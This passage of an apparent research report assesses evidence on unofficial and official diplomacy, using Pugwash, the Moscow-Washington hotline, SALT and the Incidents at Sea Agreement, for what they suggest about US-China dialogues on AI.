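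*Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) examines five conflicts in which unofficial methods such as these workshops came before formal negotiations. Because prenegotiation succeeded in all five, the comparison can show how unofficial work fits together with official mediation when things go well, but not how often similar workshops failed.

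Even a clear link to the Oslo accords would show only that the workshops helped change policy. The accords did not bring lasting peace, and Israelis and Palestinians were fighting again within a decade.

### How to test a dialogue on AI

A convener could run a proper experiment by finding forty suitable people for a dialogue with twenty places, choosing twenty of them by lot and inviting the rest the following year. Both groups would answer the same questions.

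With so few people, however, the experiment would probably miss a real effect. If the dialogue shifted participants' views by 0.39 standard deviations, a standard statistical test would detect this less than a quarter of the time. Pooling the results of ten dialogues with the same design would raise the chance above 95%, or somewhat less if people in the same room influence each other. Conveners may still refuse to assign places by lottery, because they value a dialogue for the particular people who attend, and few would risk excluding someone like a former defence minister.

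Asking participants for predictions would be more useful than asking how they feel about the other country. They could predict, for example, whether Beijing will publish the results of a safety test within a year, or whether Washington will answer a warning within a day. Researchers could later check these predictions against what happened. If those who attended the dialogue predicted better than those still waiting to attend, the dialogue would have improved their understanding, whether or not it made them more trusting.

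Opinion surveys in the United States, China and Europe are cheaper but harder to interpret. Suppose a poll finds that most American experts expect China to break an agreement on AI. They are mistaken only if China would keep it, and asking Chinese officials won't settle that, since they have a strong incentive to say it would.

Surveys can more easily detect mistakes about what the other side thinks. Researchers could ask American experts what share of their Chinese counterparts worry about losing control of advanced AI, and then ask the Chinese experts whether they do. If the Americans guessed 20% and the answer was 60%, a dialogue could correct the error without anyone having to trust a promise. The Chinese answers would have to be anonymous to be credible, however. Kimmel's poll covered only which topics suited official talks, so it shows little about how accurately either country sees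 the other's intentions.

### Do combined tracks work better?

A researcher can also compare many conflicts, rather than individuals, to see which kinds of diplomacy ended well. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt did this for mediation, in which a third party helps opponents reach a settlement. He compared official mediation, unofficial mediation and combinations of the two. Founders Pledge calls the study one of the few attempts to compare these approaches quantitatively.

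Official mediation was generally more effective than unofficial mediation, and a combination of the two was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. If official mediation alone succeeded in 40% of cases, for example, the combination would succeed in about 48%.

The value of an extra eight successes in a hundred depends on what counts as a success. Landwehr (2019), in *The Impact and Diversity of Mediation Leverage*, points out that researchers have not found a comprehensive definition of success, and that success and effectiveness differ. A ceasefire that collapses after a month might count as a success in one study and a failure in another. A signed settlement shows one of the four outcomes, that governments changed their policy, but it does not show that either could rely on the other to keep to the agreement.

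A selection effect could also produce the whole difference. In the invented example below, unofficial mediation has no effect. Easy disputes end in a settlement 60% of the time and hard ones 20%, whoever mediates.

| | Official mediation alone | Official and unofficial together |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes settled | 30 of 50 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Hard disputes settled | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
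| **All disputes settled** | **40 of 100 (40%)** | **48 of 100 (48%)** |

The combined tracks again appear 1.2 times as effective, but only because they handled more of the easy disputes. Founders Pledge gives several reasons this might happen in practice. Parties to milder disputes may be more willing to accept mediation. Organisers of unofficial talks may prefer conflicts where they can show results. Governments that badly want a settlement may welcome every kind of help, in which case the unofficial talks reflect their determination rather than cause the outcome.

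A statistician who knows which disputes are easy can compare easy disputes with other easy ones and hard disputes with other hard ones, as the first two rows of the table do, and the apparent benefit disappears. Researchers can record some things that make a dispute hard, such as the number of deaths, but not how much each leader privately wants to settle.

The distortion can also make unofficial mediation look less effective than it is. Suppose that it raises the chance of a settlement by ten percentage points in every dispute, but that organisers mostly go where official mediators are struggling. If 70 of their 100 disputes are hard, they will see 42 settlements, barely more than the 40 for official mediation alone. The 1.2 could therefore be too low or too high. Founders Pledge treats it as weak evidence, which seems right.

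Mediation also differs from the AI dialogues in ways that better statistics wouldn't correct for. A mediator usually enters a conflict that has already begun, and observers can see whether the fighting stops. The United States and China are not at war, have no mediator, and are discussing a technology whose dangers lie partly in the future. If no AI disaster happens in the next ten years, it will be hard to say whether the dialogues helped prevent one.

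### From changed people to changed states

Even if an ideal experiment proved that dialogues make American and Chinese experts understand each other better, both governments might behave as they did before.

Contact researchers have argued for decades about whether meeting a few members of a group changes attitudes toward the group as a whole. The psychologist Yehuda Amir accepted that contact under good conditions makes participants think better of each other, but doubted that this extends to the rest of the other group. An American might conclude, for example, that Professor Li is reasonable but the Chinese government is not. The political scientist Hugh Donald Forbes went further in 1997, arguing that contact can cure individual prejudice but not group conflict. Pettigrew and Tropp reply that many social psychologists would reject this distinction. They argue that if people who meet a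 few members of a group come to think better of the whole group, contact already has an effect at the group level.

That reply works better for neighbourhoods than for states. When white residents of a town become less prejudiced, relations in the town improve directly, because those residents are the people who hire, rent out homes and vote. Twenty people at a dialogue on AI don't decide how their countries use it. Founders Pledge doubts that changes in individual attitudes would produce change at the national level, and says that prejudice may not be a major cause of conflict between states. The United States and China, for example, could compete over military AI without any prejudice, simply because both want the lead.

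Average effects are also less informative in diplomacy than in an experiment. A dialogue that persuades nineteen of twenty delegates has a large average effect, but it may achieve nothing if the leadership consults only the twentieth. Persuading that delegate alone might change a policy, even though the statistics would show little effect. Changing someone's mind can even reduce their influence, if colleagues at home decide that they have become too sympathetic to the other side.

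Little evidence exists on transfer, the step in which ideas pass from unofficial to official talks. A report by Inclusive Peace (2023), an organisation that studies peace processes, finds that it is unclear how this happens and calls for an approach based on evidence. Experiments can't easily supply that evidence, because researchers can't randomly assign governments to listen to their experts. Researchers can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking each step against documents and testimony. For a dialogue on AI, they would need to know who briefed which official, what that official already believed, and whether the idea then appeared in a decision that would otherwise have been different.

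## Pugwash and other unofficial dialogues of the Cold War

From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. Historians have traced the effects of Pugwash more closely than those of any other unofficial dialogue. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its admirers credit it with helping bring about several arms control treaties.

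The Pugwash conferences grew out of a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the expense of the businessman Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). Eaton's friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later became an embarrassment, and money was short after the American participants broke with Eaton. The American group thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 but in most years made do with about half that (Karnofsky 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*).

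A small committee of senior scientists ran the conferences. It chose participants largely by personal recommendation, kept the discussions confidential, and organized picnics, concerts and cocktail parties for the evenings. Its members often said that scientists shared a common language and could set their national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call these claims "myths" because delegates argued along national lines throughout, but think the myths helped bring people back after bad meetings.

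### How Moscow chose and instructed its scientists

Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's approval to accept an invitation. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) uses the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to show how the Party managed them. The Party's top leadership approved a delegation of four for the 1957 meeting. Three were scientists, led by the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a Party member since 1932. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

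The Soviet delegates to the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, received twelve pages of instructions. They were to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched a few months earlier, press for an end to nuclear tests, and maintain that the peaceful use of nuclear energy posed no danger. Before the third conference, later that year, Moscow told its delegates to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East.

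When Pugwash met in Moscow in 1960, the public statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". The report that the Soviet delegation had to make afterwards described accusations and arguments from the start, and named the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as someone who kept provoking them. Neither document is good evidence of what the participants thought, because the organisers wanted to show harmony and the Soviet scientists had to show that they had defended the Party line if they hoped to travel again.

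Critics in the West called Pugwash a Communist front, and the Soviet Communist Party did use it for propaganda. In August 1957 the Party got 198 Soviet scientists to sign a statement that praised Pugwash and backed the latest Soviet proposal, a pause in nuclear tests without inspections. The Party's control also kept dissenters away. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982 to criticise Soviet science diplomacy. The second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for.

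However, Soviet scientists also used the same system to pass American ideas up to the Party leadership. In 1958 the Hungarian-American physicist Leo Szilárd suggested private talks between small groups of American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme proposed this to Khrushchev in June, and the Party leadership agreed within weeks, though the meeting did not take place that year. In 1959 Topchiev passed the leadership a paper in which Szilárd argued that each country should rely on its ability to destroy the other's cities. Topchiev called this a "cynical price list" and advised against publishing it, partly because the Soviet press would then have to attack Szilárd, who was a useful contact. The leaders therefore received an American idea that contradicted their policy, although Topchiev's summary of it was hostile.

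The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Soviet scientists had much less freedom to criticise their government than Western scientists did, but much better access to it. Western scientists often struggled to get their governments' attention. Persuading one Soviet scientist in private might therefore be very valuable to an American delegate.

The US government also interfered, though less thoroughly. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some scientists who advised the government on arms control from pursuing separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

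### Smaller groups and other forums

It was hard to change anyone's mind at a conference where dozens of delegates had to negotiate a public statement. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) argues that scientists needed a smaller forum to have any political effect. The main one was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, which participants first proposed at the Moscow conference in 1960. Doty led the American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975.

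The Dartmouth Conferences also began in 1960, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The magazine editor Norman Cousins organised them for writers, businesspeople and other prominent citizens as well as scientists, and they continued throughout the Cold War. Cousins also carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. Much later, when official relations were again very poor, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on arms control, which in 1981 began regular talks with a group from the Soviet Academy.

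Some of these meetings shared participants. Around 1960, Doty belonged to an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT whose other members included Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and Jerome Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that modern arms control grew out of an American community of this kind, which developed the ideas at home and then spread them abroad. He compared Pugwash to a "switchboard" that made and maintained the connections. If that is right, the dialogues mattered mainly because they spread ideas between countries, and the most important of these was an argument against missile defence.

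### The argument against missile defences

In the early 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles, which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A group of American scientists came to believe that these defenses would make the world less safe.

To begin with, they doubted that a defence could be good enough. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explained why in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). If a defender shoots down 10% of a fleet of conventional bombers on each raid, 100 bombers become 90, then 81, and the attacker eventually runs out. With nuclear weapons, a single bomber that gets through can destroy a city, and a defence that stopped 90 of 100 warheads would still let ten through.

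Defences would also speed up the arms race. An attacker that wanted 100 warheads to reach their targets would need to launch 1,000, and building more warheads would probably be cheaper than building a better defence.

The third part of the argument concerns a crisis, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that each country has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 850 of the other's before launch. Without defences, the victim could still fire back 150, so attacking would be suicidal. If the attacker has a defence that can stop 200 warheads, it can stop all 150. Attacking first now looks survivable, and waiting looks dangerous because leaders on both sides know that their opponents can make the same calculation. Defences could therefore help to start a war even if both countries had built them out of fear.

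### Who changed their minds

Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann took this argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Soviet scientists were hard to persuade because their government officially favoured complete disarmament, while the argument assumed that both countries would keep enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so they had little interest in preserving America's ability to retaliate.

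The most detailed account of what happened next is in Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 history of how scientists and activists influenced Soviet policy. In 2022 the researcher Rani Martin reviewed that evidence, dividing the case for unofficial dialogue into six claims and assessing how well Pugwash supports each one.

The best-documented convert is the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. Sources on his views vary, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him both before and after thought that further informal meetings with American scientists in between had changed his view. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* also dates the crucial conversations to 1964 and names two senior scientists who later helped to persuade the Soviet government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet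 nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy.

Martin considers this strong evidence that dialogue changed what participants wanted. That seems right for a few important people, but extending it to Soviet scientists in general is an inference.

Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defences without the dialogues, after thinking about the problem themselves or reading American articles. But Evangelista describes these people as unusually independent thinkers, and the articles dealt mainly with what was good for the United States. In person, an American could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections, and try again a few months later. Martin finds weak but positive evidence that the dialogues were necessary for the change in Soviet views.

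Much of this history depends on participants' memories, and people like to think that their years of work achieved something. Evangelista quotes a 1972 report to the Academy in which Millionshchikov, who was seeking continued government support at the time, listed six treaties that he thought had come out of Pugwash proposals, including the ban on biological weapons.

One piece of testimony is harder to dismiss as boasting because it comes from the Soviet side and credits the Americans. In the 1980s, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues, recalling that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and counterproductive, and asking whether the Americans had changed their minds (von Hippel 2013). The Soviet scientists had a motive to flatter, since they wanted help against President Reagan's new plan for missile defences.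 They also placed the persuasion in the late 1960s rather than 1964. Still, they had little reason to invent a story in which their own side had been wrong, and their account fits what the Americans remembered. The persuasion very probably happened, though its exact date is uncertain.

### From the scientists to the leadership

The evidence for the next link is much weaker. Soviet Pugwash participants could reach Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, as well as the premier, Alexei Kosygin, and the commission that handled arms control, but there is very little evidence that they raised missile defence with them. Evangelista searched the Soviet archives and found less than one might hope, according to notes of a 1994 conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994).

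The remaining evidence is circumstantial. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute caught the attention of political leaders. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's study group. Evangelista also thinks the delegation's KGB man could have reported directly to the Soviet leadership. If so, the surveillance that made the Soviet delegates hard to trust may have helped their ideas reach that leadership.

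Soviet officials eventually used the American argument, in public and in private talks. Evangelista takes this as a sign that somebody had taught it to them. Martin is less sure, because a government that wants a deal may use the other side's argument without believing it.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the scientists. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, Kosygin met President Johnson in New Jersey. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defences, Kosygin indignantly rejected the argument. The scientists may have needed more time, but the meeting also shows that Soviet leaders could hear the argument directly from American officials.

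### Did the treaty need the scientists?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, negotiated in the official SALT talks, limited the two countries to two missile-defence sites each. Two years later they cut this to one. Under these limits, neither could defend its whole territory. Kubbig makes the boldest claim for the scientists' role, writing that the Americans in Pugwash and the study group brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position".

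Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in nuclear missiles, so it could negotiate as an equal. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control success. Practical objections also mattered around 1980, when, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Soviet leadership rejected a plan to put missile interceptors in orbit as too costly and too vulnerable.

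Evangelista replies that none of these motives was decisive in 1972, because some Soviet experts still believed that defences could be made to work. A government that believed this would not have given them up just to improve relations. Martin finds two accounts about equally likely. In one, the leaders' advisers had already lost faith in the technology, and the leaders would have signed the treaty regardless of what the scientists said. In the other, enough optimism about the technology remained that the scientists' argument was crucial.

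Those odds limit how much credit Pugwash can have. Suppose that, if the second account is right, there is an 80% chance that the treaty needed the scientists. The overall probability that it needed them is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Martin calls the case "a big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which is too strong for a treaty that probably would have happened anyway. But a 40% chance of having been necessary for a major treaty would still be remarkable for a few conferences.

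| Martin's six claims about dialogue | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It produces new policy ideas | No positive evidence | American scientists developed the argument at home |
| It changes what participants want | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation came round during 1964 |
| They would not have changed otherwise | Weak positive evidence | Soviet scientists had few other ways to discuss the subject with Americans |
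| Participants pass ideas to governments and change policy | Weak positive evidence | They had access to leaders, but few records show what they told them |
| It shares information and builds relationships, so that each side expects the other to keep an agreement | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships | Scientists came to trust each other, but governments probably did not |
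| It advances solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence | The treaty improved relations but had little direct effect on the arms race |

The fifth verdict matters most for trust. The scientists' friendships helped them to argue about policy, but Martin sees no sign that those friendships made either government more confident the other would keep its word. Each government used its own satellites and other means to check the other's compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

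Martin used Evangelista's evidence, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. Both also chose a famous case. Dialogues that achieved nothing rarely attract historians, which makes unofficial diplomacy look better than it is. Even Pugwash's other successes can look smaller on closer examination. British Pugwash (2025) credits Pugwash with helping to end the Vietnam War, because a 1967 meeting led to a secret channel to Hanoi. McNamara later said that this channel had laid the foundation for the Paris peace negotiations. But the channel broke down within months, and the war lasted until 1975. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, describe the organisation's impact on world politics as "modest".

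Martin answers that a few very large successes may account for most of the value of unofficial diplomacy, in which case the most famous example is the right one to study. This is a fair reply to the claim that dialogue never works, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to pay for the next one. If a success is worth 100 times the cost of a dialogue, dialogues are worth twice their cost on average when one in 50 succeeds, but only half their cost when one in 200 does. A funder can't tell from a single success which rate is closer to the truth.

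### The black boxes of 1962

Another Pugwash idea is easier to trace but had less effect. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies.

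In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed a way round this. Each nuclear power would host sealed, automatic seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". The host could not tamper with the instruments without leaving traces, and no foreigners would have to live in the country to run them. Better recordings would also leave fewer suspicious events for inspectors to investigate on site.

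On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. This is better evidence of transfer than anything in the missile-defence case, because a Soviet leader's letter included a specific proposal that scientists had made three months earlier. But an American government panel had looked at unmanned seismic stations in 1959, so Pugwash may have made the idea acceptable to Moscow rather than invented it.

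The offer revived the talks, but they still failed. Washington wanted eight to ten inspections a year and later came down to seven. Khrushchev thought he had already met the American terms, because he understood that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying so. Informal contact had helped solve a technical problem, but another informal conversation left Khrushchev feeling cheated.

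In August 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests, the hardest kind to detect, and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which a country could detect from outside, so it didn't need black boxes. British Pugwash counts the black-box proposal among the organisation's contributions to the treaty, and the literature review that Karnofsky summarises quotes people close to the negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. They may be right that the meetings kept hopes of an agreement alive. But the scientists' best idea was meant for underground tests, which the treaty left out, so it can't be the reason the treaty succeeded.

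### Measuring tests in the 1980s

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan that critics called "Star Wars". Soviet scientists formed the committee that wrote to their American colleagues in response to the plan. One of its leaders was Evgenii Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Party leadership on advanced weapons and later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985.

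In return, the Americans sometimes offered advice about their own country. The Soviet government was insisting that it would not reduce its missiles unless the United States limited Star Wars. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, told his hosts in Moscow that if both countries started to disarm first, political support for Star Wars in the United States would collapse. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to Star Wars. Stone's advice may have contributed, but others, including Sakharov, were giving Gorbachev the same advice, and the Soviet economy could not afford the arms race.

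Unofficial contact had its most concrete result in nuclear testing. In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Each side would help the other set up seismic stations near the main nuclear test site in its own country. Velikhov and the American physicist Thomas Cochran led the project, and by July American scientists were recording seismic data in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

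The project produced measurements that someone who distrusted both governments could use. The instruments recorded how well seismic waves travelled through the rock around the test site, which indicated how small an explosion a monitoring network might detect. Soviet scientists had said for years that their country would accept monitoring. Now it had let foreigners bring equipment close to one of its most secret places, which a government planning to cheat would have been much less willing to do.

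The seismic recordings were useful whatever the Soviet motive for allowing them, though sceptics could reasonably call the access propaganda. Gorbachev wanted to embarrass Reagan for refusing to stop testing, and when the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. But propaganda was a much smaller problem when Americans could read the instruments themselves than in 1958, when it was serious because a Soviet delegate could offer only words that the Party had approved.

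It is harder to show that the project changed official policy. In 1988 each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions came into force in 1990, with new verification rules. Evangelista lists the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of unofficial movements. According to the review that Karnofsky summarises, Gorbachev told the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views, though this may have been partly courtesy. Gorbachev was also opening the Soviet Union to inspection in other areas and might have allowed the official measurements without the scientists' example. The scientists did show, two years before the governments tried it, that foreigners could work beside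 a Soviet test site and collect useful data.

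## Official Cold War talks and crisis channels

While scientists at Pugwash argued about missile defences, the American and Soviet governments set up their own channels. The officials who used them could make commitments for their governments, and declassified records show much of what they said. A few of these channels kept working through the worst years of the Cold War, while others continued for years as Moscow broke the treaties under discussion.

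### The hotline

The hotline is the best known of these channels and the obvious comparison for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026. The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials in 1958. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) says that negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly the two leaders needed a hotline. The agreement of June 1963 created a teletype link, which printed messages. Officials preferred it to a telephone because a leader might speak in anger or an interpreter might make a mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first test message was about a quick brown fox, and operators tested the line every day afterwards.

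The leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. They had not used the line in the weeks before the war, when it might have done more good. Kosygin's opening message was so vague that Simon and Simon suspect Moscow had drafted it before the fighting began. On 10 June Kosygin threatened that unless Israel stopped fighting, the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military". Johnson made no threat in return and reported that Israel was about to stop. The two leaders ended the confrontation with six messages in little more than three hours.

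The hotline was most useful when the other side could check what it read. Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of joining the attack on Egypt, and complaints through ordinary diplomats had little effect. Johnson then told Kosygin on the hotline that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Moscow checked with its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes take part, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation.

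On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* describes how Johnson assured Kosygin that the American forces racing to the scene were not heading for Soviet ships. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

The line worked badly for negotiation. On 6 June Johnson's reply reached Moscow after diplomats at the United Nations in New York had started bargaining. Soviet instructions to New York were so slow that a deputy foreign minister rang on an open telephone line. On 10 June a KGB officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but the leaders had settled the matter by lunchtime.

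### Arms talks and the back channel

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and most of the State Department knew nothing of what they discussed.

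In May 1971 this back channel broke a deadlock. Moscow had wanted to limit only missile defences, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on a treaty for missile defences and a temporary freeze on offensive missiles. Because the conversations were secret, either man could explore a concession without having to defend it at home. But Kissinger worked without most of the government's technical experts, and had not insisted that the freeze include missiles on submarines. The American delegation learned of the deal late and had to help bring those missiles back into the freeze.

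Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty won wide support in both countries and in Western Europe, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. It is unclear whether the treaty would have happened without the Pugwash scientists. The freeze limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads.

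### A commission for suspected cheating

The 1972 treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private in Geneva, usually twice a year, to discuss suspected violations. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* records that both governments had asked for such a body. Its delegates had evidence to argue about because the treaty let each country watch the other with its own satellites and sensors and, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, banned interference with them.

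In the 1970s the commission dealt fairly well with ambiguous cases. In 1975, for example, the Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles. The Soviets denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviets objected to large shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

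The commission could not settle the dispute over the radar near Krasnoyarsk. American analysts concluded that Soviet planning for the radar must have begun by 1978, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, so Moscow was preparing a violation while its delegates attended the commission's regular sessions. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that the governments could still resolve this and the other disputes. The commission kept producing agreements on other subjects, including two in June 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

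By 1988 the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about the terms of a settlement. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place but said that its cost made it hard to give up, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. That July he publicly offered to dismantle it if Washington would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. American delegates to that year's treaty review had instructions, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, to state their position and "refrain from entering into negotiations", and the meeting ended without a deal.

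Even a commission that worked perfectly could not have saved détente, the easing of tension that Nixon and Brezhnev had begun. American and Soviet leaders met in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and again in 1979 to sign a second SALT treaty. But they never agreed on what détente allowed them to do in other parts of the world. Soviet leaders saw no contradiction between arms control and helping their allies in Angola and Ethiopia, while many Americans felt deceived. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never approved it.

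### Rules for ships and aircraft

One agreement from the 1972 summit kept working through this collapse. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships had often bumped or threatened each other. Two collisions in the Sea of Japan in 1967 caused only dents and damaged guardrails (Griffiths, 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*), but Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said afterwards that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. In 1968 a Soviet bomber flying close to an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

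Naval staff negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, the historian Richard Moss writes for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans refused, and Moscow accepted general rules of conduct on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question.

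The rules required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. They barred crews from simulating attacks or shining lights at the other ship's bridge, and pilots from performing aerobatics overhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy also had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés, and attend an annual review.

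*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that US-Soviet incidents at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes these figures from a 2009 article and does not say what counted as an incident. *Incidents at Sea*, Charles Bogart's review of a book on the subject by the naval historian David Winkler, says that Winkler lists about 250 hostile encounters, so the 100 a year probably included many minor ones. The fall also came during détente, when encounters might have become less hostile anyway.

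Better evidence comes from periods of tension. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours without a serious incident between them. In 1985, long after détente had ended, the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were still far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. That is only an official's impression, but good relations cannot easily explain the decline he described.

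In April 1980, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations, most or all of them around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise. With Soviet troops in Afghanistan, the head of the American navy considered postponing the annual review in May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser talked the department out of it. Postponement might have let Moscow claim that the Americans had broken the agreement, and the review existed to deal with complaints like these.

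The American delegation went to Moscow but declined lavish entertainment outside the capital. Its Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Visits became much more modest in later years, and one Soviet delegation's outings included a home and garden shop in Virginia. The reviews still changed how both navies behaved. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

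The agreement couldn't stop a confrontation that governments wanted. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. According to Griffiths, the admirals discussed the incident with remarkable "openness and frankness" at their review four months later. Their recommendations led to a political agreement on the right of passage in 1989.

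Both navies had reason to keep the reviews going, because each had crews at risk and could retaliate in kind if harassed. Pedrozo adds that the agreement raised the Soviet navy's standing by treating it as the American navy's equal. According to Moss, as of 2017 the two navies were still holding reviews, though with gaps of several years, and Russian jets were still flying dangerously close to American ships.

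### The 1983 war scare

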